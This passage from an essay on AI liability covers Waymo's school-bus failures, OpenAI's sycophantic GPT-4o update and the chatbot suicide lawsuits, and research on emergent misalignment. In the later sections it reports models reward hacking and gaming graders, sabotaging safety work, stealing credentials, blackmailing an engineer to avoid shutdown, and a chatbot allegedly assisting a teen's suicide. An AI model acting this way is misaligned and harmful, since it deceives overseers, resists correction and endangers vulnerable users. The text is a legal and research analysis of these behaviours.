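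Similar incidents should count for more with driverless cars than with human drivers. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a mistake by one is evidence about all of them, whereas one taxi driver ignoring a school bus is little evidence of how the firm's other drivers behave.

Knowledge of a failure can also be confined to one part of a company. Some engineers at General Motors knew for about a decade that an ignition switch in its small cars could slip and cut the power. Colleagues investigating why airbags failed to open in crashes took years to connect the problem to the switch, which the company eventually linked to 124 deaths. An ordinary negligence claim can usually rely on what the engineers knew, since their knowledge normally counts as the company's. Punitive damages are harder to get. In Florida, a claimant must show that managers knowingly took part in or condoned the misconduct,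 or that the company was itself grossly negligent. Either would be fairly easy to investigate at Waymo, where a committee and then a board discussed the school buses on recorded dates.

### When carrying on becomes reckless

Recklessness requires both an unjustified risk and awareness of that risk. Continued operation therefore becomes reckless when a company knows of a serious failure and has a workable way to reduce the danger while it looks for a fix, but carries on as before without a good reason.

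Waymo probably wasn't reckless between 30 October and 17 November. It was already installing a fix, it had no record of anyone being hurt, and the process took 18 days. Its position got much worse after 1 December, because it then knew that cars with the fix were still passing buses, and it had turned down a specific request to keep the cars away. If one of them had hit a child getting off a bus that January, the family would have had a strong argument for recklessness. Waymo could have answered that it was not indifferent, because it was collecting data with the district to improve its cars. But it could have done that work and restricted its service at the same time.

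Tesla had far longer to act than Waymo. When McGee crashed, 19 months after the NTSB made its two recommendations, Tesla had adopted neither. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

### The reward for not looking

If liability increases with knowledge, a company may prefer not to know about faults in its systems. Waymo's monitoring recorded a car passing a bus before anyone had issued a ticket for the fault, and the company's recall report gives a dated account of who decided what. That account would help a claimant's lawyer, and a company that didn't monitor its cars would have no such record.

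The law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the problem is especially serious for developers of the most advanced AI models. He argues that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to discover these. Outsiders could catch Waymo because school buses carry cameras, but conversations with a chatbot are private, and often only the developer can search them for signs of harm.

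In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $1 million testing a new chatbot. There is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a serious fault, which the tests would reveal. The fault would cost $2 million to fix and would do $20 million of harm if left alone. On average, testing and fixing any fault costs $1.4 million and prevents $4 million of harm, so the developer ought to test. The liability rule determines whether testing saves the developer money.

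| Liability rule | Expected liability without testing | Does testing save the developer money? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only for faults it actually knew about | Nothing | No |
| It has a duty to test, and claimants prove a breach a quarter of the time | $1 million | No |
| It has a duty to test, and claimants prove a breach half the time | $2 million | Yes |
| It pays for all the harm, whatever it knew | $4 million | Yes |
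| It pays whatever it knew, but claimants prove what caused the harm only 30% of the time | $1.2 million | No |

A duty to test is the most obvious reply to the objection, and the law already imposes one to some extent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, an American appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had to test their products. Courts also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that this applies only if the defendant believes something is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that never thinks to run a test doesn't meet that standard. The duty to test works best for familiar dangers such as sudden braking, where everybody knows what the test should be, but badly for new kinds of AI behaviour, because a claimant must convince a court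 years later that a reasonable developer would have looked for them.

Compulsory incident reporting makes ignorance harder to maintain, but its effect depends on which incidents the rule covers. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. Waymo told the regulator about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But NHTSA learned about the school buses from the news, because no car had hit anything and so no report was required. A reporting rule should therefore include dangerous near misses. However, companies find most near misses by monitoring their own systems, so a company that monitors less will have less to report.

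Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but anyone they hurt can still sue them. AI regulators could similarly waive some fines for developers who report failures early, without limiting victims' claims.

Protecting whistleblowers helps when somebody inside the company knows of a danger and managers would rather not hear about it. NHTSA can pay informants a share of the penalties it collects, and in 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported safety defects. Employees can also make it harder for a company to deny that it had notice, as some of OpenAI's testers did when they raised doubts about a ChatGPT update before its release. But a whistleblower can reveal only what somebody has already found out,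 so staff have nothing to report if the company never tests for the danger.

Liability that doesn't depend on knowledge, such as strict liability, removes the most direct reward for ignorance, because the developer in the example would pay for the harm whether or not it had looked. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can solve the whole problem, partly because claimants must still prove that the system caused their injury, and the developer's own research may be the best evidence of it. This concern is fairly minor for car crashes, where the cause is usually clear, but much greater for chatbots, whose effect on a particular person is hard to isolate.

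He suggests keeping negligence but letting a claim go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly performs less safely than people could expect. Developers would then benefit less from ignorance, because the claimant wouldn't first have to find out what they knew. But his main remedy is regulation before any harm occurs, with officials or independent experts checking that developers investigate risks properly. NHTSA's questions to Waymo give some idea of how this could work. The regulator didn't have to wait for an injury before demanding every test and analysis relating to the school buses, including those still planned, and Waymo faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer.

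## ChatGPT's flattery and the chatbot death lawsuits

Some OpenAI testers raised doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, before its release. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

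### How a reward for approval produced flattery

OpenAI starts each update by fine-tuning the model on good example answers. The model then generates its own answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give each one. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

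Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. Each answer's total score is (1 − w) × E + w × T, where E is its score on the existing signals, T is its score on the thumbs signal, and w is that signal's weight. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Answer | Existing signals (E) | Thumbs signal (T) | Total if w is 30% | Total if w is 50% |
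|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Once the thumbs signal carries more than about 43% of the weight, training favours flattery, although nobody has told the model to flatter anyone.

OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

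OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good. The small number of users who got it in an A/B test also seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained to win approval. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and launched it.

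By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when the measurements look good.

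OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but the launch looks careless. The company knew about the risk and could easily have tested for it, and its own experts had noticed something wrong. A claimant would find it harder to prove that the update caused an injury, because it lasted only a few days.

### What the Raines say OpenAI chose

The best-known death case concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' lawyers nevertheless quote OpenAI's apology for the update as evidence about the model Adam used. The apology shows that GPT-4o could flatter users, but the family still has to prove that the earlier versions did too.

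Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their son, Adam. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the revised statement of the Raines' case, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and by March was spending nearly four hours a day on it. ChatGPT allegedly gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a note. The complaint also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden.

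Several of the family's allegations belong under induced behaviour because they concern features that OpenAI allegedly chose in order to hold users' attention. GPT-4o stored personal details in a memory that was on by default, used phrases that suggested human empathy, and affirmed whatever users felt. OpenAI chose the memory feature, but described it as a convenience, which is a plausible reason for having it. The family's lawyers will need internal documents to show that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent.

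The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, provides firmer evidence. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this refusal with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The lawyers blame the February change, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have turned to ChatGPT more often anyway.

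Like Grok's system prompt, OpenAI's rules show what the developer wanted. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep talking to people in Adam's position, and it did. That rule is defensible, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. But OpenAI also instructed ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm, so the alleged help with methods broke those instructions. The lawyers reply that the rules contradicted each other and were bound to fail, which is an allegation of careless design.

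Later suits make similar claims about attention. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, describing flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to raise engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT produced "dark philosophical statements" designed to keep his son talking (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI will find it harder to claim ignorance in the Habib case, because the Raines had sued it eight months before Mathias died.

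### Warnings and shortened tests

The Raines' other main allegations concern negligence. Their lawyers say that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. They rely on press reports for the claim about testing. The rush reflects badly on OpenAI, but its connection to Adam's death is weak. The team whose work OpenAI compressed was looking for catastrophic risks, and the company had another eleven months before he died to test how the model treated vulnerable users.

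The kind of test probably mattered more than the time allowed for testing. The lawyers infer from figures published with a later model, GPT-5, that OpenAI first tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that it scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. GPT-4o scored 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI therefore knew of this weakness by then, but the statement doesn't show when it found out. If it knew before April 2025 and did nothing to protect users, it was arguably reckless. If it found out later, the family must argue that a reasonable developer would have tested long conversations sooner.

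The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software also flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI never cut a conversation short. ChatGPT would, however, refuse to provide the full text of a copyrighted book. A software flag is not quite the same as an employee's knowledge, and having staff read private conversations has real drawbacks. But OpenAI already had the detection system, so sending the worst cases to a person looks like a reasonable precaution.

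*Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that a school told a 13-year-old's parents about her conversations with Google's AI, but only after she had been discussing suicide with it for months. Her parents are suing Google.

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 involve more direct notice. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families accuse OpenAI of negligence for not alerting the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI said it banned the account in 2025 but judged that the activity didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. If that account is accurate, its staff made a decision about a particular person, which they never did about Adam.

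Other allegations fall under negligence too:

- Seven suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). If managers read those warnings, recklessness would be the better description.
- Texas sued in October 2026 over weak age checks and parental controls, as well as misleading safety claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).
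- Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and wants Altman held personally liable. Florida's suit overlaps with those of the eight states, whose main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. That charge fits neither induced behaviour nor negligence, because it concerns what the company told its customers rather than what its chatbot did. It may also be the easiest to prove, since a state can usually punish a misleading claim without showing that it led to a particular death.

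### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. Although the repeated directions to seek help support OpenAI's case on causation, they weaken its case on notice, because a system that recommends help so often to one user has repeatedly detected a crisis.

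OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT, since its terms prohibit using it for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's permission. This defence is weak because American product law generally requires a maker to guard against misuse it can foresee. OpenAI expected people to talk to ChatGPT about suicide, so it wrote rules for those conversations.

Malik adds in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company relies on a limit on its liability. If that limit is in the terms of service, it could be hard to enforce, because minors in California can usually cancel their contracts.

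Another defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*. This defence fits a forum that hosts users' posts much better than a chatbot that writes its own replies.

OpenAI's better argument is that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. Even if OpenAI won this point, it would still face the negligence claims.

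When a user has attacked someone else, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the attack was coming. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI will have more trouble claiming ignorance over Tumbler Ridge, because it had already flagged the user's account.

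None of the main cases against OpenAI had reached a verdict by early December 2026. A California court first grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths of people aged 16 to 48 across eight of these cases. The group has since grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, who has yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August and that Microsoft is also a defendant.

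A separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns a murder-suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause the case. The Tumbler Ridge suits and the states' suits are also pending.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An earlier case produced the most important ruling so far on whether such claims can go ahead. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

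In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes her as rejecting the argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. Her wording, which Hilbert quotes, was more cautious. She declined to treat the output as speech "at this stage", so she could have changed her mind after hearing evidence.

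Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Missing age checks are clearly a matter of design. The distinction is much harder to apply when a claimant objects to what a chatbot said but blames the design for producing those words.

Conway kept Google in the case as the possible maker of a component. The founders had worked on conversational models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model and supplied computing services. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided the wrong, because Garcia alleged that it already knew the technology was dangerous. A supplier in that position may be liable even though it never ran the app.

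Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. No jury heard her case and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

### The malice finding in K.G.M. v. Meta

Social media companies have already faced a jury over similar allegations. K.G.M., a young Californian who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood, claimed that their design had addicted her and damaged her mental health. Hilbert explains that Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not decisions about design. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reports that her later ruling allowed juries to hear the first of thousands of such cases.

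The jury's finding of malice in March 2026 is encouraging for the families suing OpenAI. They too could establish malice by showing that the company consciously disregarded safety, without proving that it wanted to hurt anyone.

The comparison works best for the allegation that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT hard to leave. K.G.M. complained about design that kept her using the apps, and the companies plainly wanted people to use them. Adam's parents make that complaint too, but they also object to particular replies that OpenAI's rules discouraged. A finding about one set of features also doesn't settle another case. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that Meta's lawyer called even the cases of the next two social media plaintiffs "fundamentally different".

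### Signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as do 0.01% of messages. Hilbert applies these rates to 900 million users and 20 billion messages a week, which gives 630,000 people and two million messages. This assumes the rates have not changed as ChatGPT has grown.

The figure of 630,000 doesn't show how many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, which would be three million of ChatGPT's 900 million users if they resembled the general population. The two figures measure different things, because a person with schizophrenia may show no signs of it in a week's chats, but 630,000 is clearly low enough to be explained without any effect from the chatbot. People may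 also turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell.

Detecting rare conditions is error-prone as well. Suppose 270,000 users show such signs and the software finds 80% of them, or 216,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.046% of everybody else, that adds about 414,000 people, for a total of 630,000. About two-thirds of the people flagged would then show no real signs. The software could also miss many people who are ill.

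OpenAI could test whether flattery makes users worse by randomly assigning them different versions of the model and comparing the groups. It already runs A/B tests, but this one would need more than two million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% rise in a rate of 0.07%. That is feasible for a company with 900 million users, though deliberately giving two million people a more flattering model would raise ethical problems.

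The estimate is much better evidence of foreseeability, because OpenAI cannot treat a user in crisis as unforeseeable when it believes that hundreds of thousands of such users are on ChatGPT every week.

### Proving that a chatbot contributed to a suicide

A family must prove that the defendant caused one particular person's death, which is unusually difficult when the death was a suicide. American courts traditionally regarded suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. They have since made exceptions, for example where a hospital or jail had custody of the person.

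In California, the defendant's fault can affect how much the family must prove. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A merely negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the victim couldn't resist the impulse to commit suicide. Proof that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hold a teenager's attention wouldn't satisfy the easier test, because it wouldn't show that OpenAI meant to cause serious distress.

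OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. The Raines can answer that the young man's parents mainly accused the counsellors of failing to act, whereas ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam practical help. The alleged help may therefore matter more to their case than the flattery. A jury can also read what ChatGPT told Adam on the night he died, whereas the effect of months of affirmation is hard to measure.

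Users who became delusional but suffered no physical injury face a further obstacle, since courts limit recovery for purely emotional harm.

### Choosing the reward but not the behaviour

The April update falls between induced behaviour and negligence. OpenAI chose to reward approval, and training produced flattery, much as the CoastRunners bot went in circles because its designers rewarded points. But OpenAI did not induce the flattery under the test of whether the company would have been pleased or annoyed by different behaviour. Its rules discouraged sycophancy, it withdrew the update, and it would have been pleased if the model had earned the same approval with honest answers.

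One objection is that the law treats a person's chosen means as intended, such as the bribe a man paid to expose a corrupt mayor. But that man chose to pay the bribe, whereas OpenAI set a goal and didn't choose how the training process reached it.

A better objection is that anyone who rewards approval should expect flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. This makes flattery foreseeable, but knowledge requires practical certainty, which the finding doesn't establish. OpenAI says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, and in the invented example they do no harm at a weight of 30%. The launch therefore belongs under negligence, or under recklessness if the people who approved it understood the testers' concerns.

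Treating such cases as negligence could give developers a reason to choose vague rewards and leave the unpleasant methods to emerge in training. Courts can address this through the duty of care by expecting more testing when a reward is vaguer. A developer that rewards its model for winning approval should at least check whether the model has started to flatter people.

The classification also changes once the developer sees what its reward produces and keeps it. If OpenAI had noticed the flattery on 27 April and kept the update because people were using ChatGPT more, it would have been choosing the flattery, and the behaviour would have been induced from then on. The Raines accuse OpenAI of something very similar with earlier versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's public account of the April update can't settle that accusation, but internal tests from 2024 might, if they compared versions of the model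 and showed that managers chose the more flattering one because it kept people talking.

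## Experiments that trace bad behaviour to training data

OpenAI could only suspect which changes had made GPT-4o flatter people, because several had gone into the same update. Researchers can get clearer answers by training copies of a model on slightly different data and comparing how the copies behave. Since 2025, researchers running such experiments have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on subjects that don't appear in the data.

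### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and received code with security holes and no warning about them. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, and this misalignment emerged from data that contained only insecure code.

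The researchers also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe alongside the original.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | Answer in the training data | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with code | Insecure code, no warning | About 20% |
| Secure | Help with code | Secure code | Almost none |
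| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Almost none |

The insecure and educational datasets contain the same answers and differ only in what the user wanted. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving bad code to a teacher doesn't imply malice but giving it to someone who trusts you does, and that the model learns the malice along with the code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the model trained on the educational dataset wrote insecure code about as often as the one trained on the insecure dataset. A developer could therefore get the behaviour it trained for without most of the side effects.

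Both results are weaker than they first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the 20% comes from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were harmful. GPT-4o barely showed this effect.

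### How far the finding holds up

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while a copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

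Other researchers disagree about the importance of model size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and misalignment, though each model was trained only once on each dataset. The subject of the data also matters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports harmful answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

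Some precautions against misalignment sacrifice little performance. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. They also removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in GPT-4o by training it in much smaller steps.

Adding harmless training data as a precaution can also hide bad behaviour from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, the models gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for a format resembling code. They call this conditional misalignment, because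 the model misbehaves only when something in the prompt resembles its training.

One of their experiments bears directly on Grok. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil, a technique that reduces misalignment once the prompt is removed. They then tested the model with new system prompts, including the lines about not being afraid to offend and reflecting the tone of a post, which xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. Those lines made misalignment especially high, but had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code. This supports the idea that a prompt can trigger bad behaviour that training has made possible, though it doesn't show how xAI trained Grok. When different companies supply the model and the prompt, both may therefore have contributed to the harm.

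### Traits that pass through meaningless data

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that looks harmless to a reader, unlike the visibly bad data Betley's team used. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

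They repeated this with a teacher that had already become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for comparison models. Training a student on its teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different parameters.

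This matters because developers routinely train models on the output of other models. A developer could read every line of such data and find nothing objectionable, so filtering the data by content isn't a sufficient precaution. The developer would also need to record which model produced the data and test that model.

### Models that learn to cheat

The CoastRunners bot scored points without finishing the race, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models do something similar when they pass an automatic test of their code without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat this way began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

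Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models readily learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Overall rates ranged from about 2% to 15%, although one model misbehaved 71% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another successful replication. It also confirms that the misbehaviour spreads less if the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting.

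Anthropic ran a larger version in August 2026. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks from the company's real training that they knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the model stole credentials, attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key, and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy an automatic grader. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack. The researchers consider the experiment a plausible guide to what would happen to a developer that made no serious effort to prevent cheating. But they deliberately selected flawed tasks, so the experiment can't show how much cheating in training it takes to cause such behaviour.

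### Training that spreads good behaviour

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model was acting alone with email and other tools.

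The researchers first tried to reduce this behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included good ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%.

The most efficient dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, was quite unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues used 3 million tokens of these conversations to match the result of 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

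Training directly on the temptation scenarios improved the test score but did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A developer that trains on its own safety test therefore weakens the test as evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic obtained these results on its own models and acknowledges that other developers may get different ones.

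### Tracing one answer to its source

All these experiments compare whole datasets. A claimant would often like something more precise, namely the documents that led a chatbot to give one particular answer. The ideal test would train the model again without a document z and measure how much the probability of the answer y changed:

influence of z = log P(y | all the data) − log P(y | all the data except z)

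Retraining a large model for every document would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result from the model's parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share ideas with the model's answer, while in smaller models they often shared only words. The influence was spread over many passages.

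A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words in the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) does this within seconds for models whose training data is public, which helps when a model has copied lyrics. But a matching passage may not have caused the output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) traced facts through 160 billion tokens of training data for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its influence method was better than ordinary text search at finding passages that affected the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact.

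The influence formula resembles the legal test of whether harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and both can miss a cause when other causes would have produced the same result. If a thousand web pages repeat a dangerous claim about medicine, removing any one of them changes almost nothing in the model's behaviour. When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, courts usually treat both as causes. For AI, a sensible approach is to test the thousand pages as a group.

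Subliminal learning is harder to trace. A text search of the numbers would find nothing about owls, so an investigator would have to know which model wrote them.

Comparison runs are usually better evidence than tracing because they show what difference a developer's decision made, but they still measure only a rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time, and a copy trained without the suspect data does so 2% of the time. The data then accounts for only about one in three of the harmful answers, so a claimant who received one couldn't show that the data was more likely than not to blame. To show that, the data would have to more than double the rate. It did so easily in the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, where the control models gave almost no harmful answers.

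### Choosing the data without choosing the effect

In a hypothetical case, a security company fine-tunes a model on insecure code to produce exercises for its engineers. It later uses the same model in a customer helpline, where the model gives dangerous medical advice. The company induced the insecure code. It didn't induce the advice, because it would have been pleased if the model had answered other questions normally, even though the advice resulted from training on data the company chose.

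Until February 2025, almost nobody could have expected such a strange result, and that was the company's better defence to negligence. This defence is much weaker for a company that fine-tunes a model on insecure code today, because the danger and several precautions have been published. Such a company could state the harmless purpose in the training examples, stop training early or use a different model for the helpline.

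The company could reply that defendants don't have to keep up with the latest research, and that most of the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested weren't consistently affected. Those points are reasonable for a small business using a small model, but not for a leading developer, whose own staff publish this research. Reward hacking also concerns more than one company. OpenAI reports that several of the most advanced models, including its own and Anthropic's, have reasoned explicitly about what their grader will reward partway through training, without special prompting.

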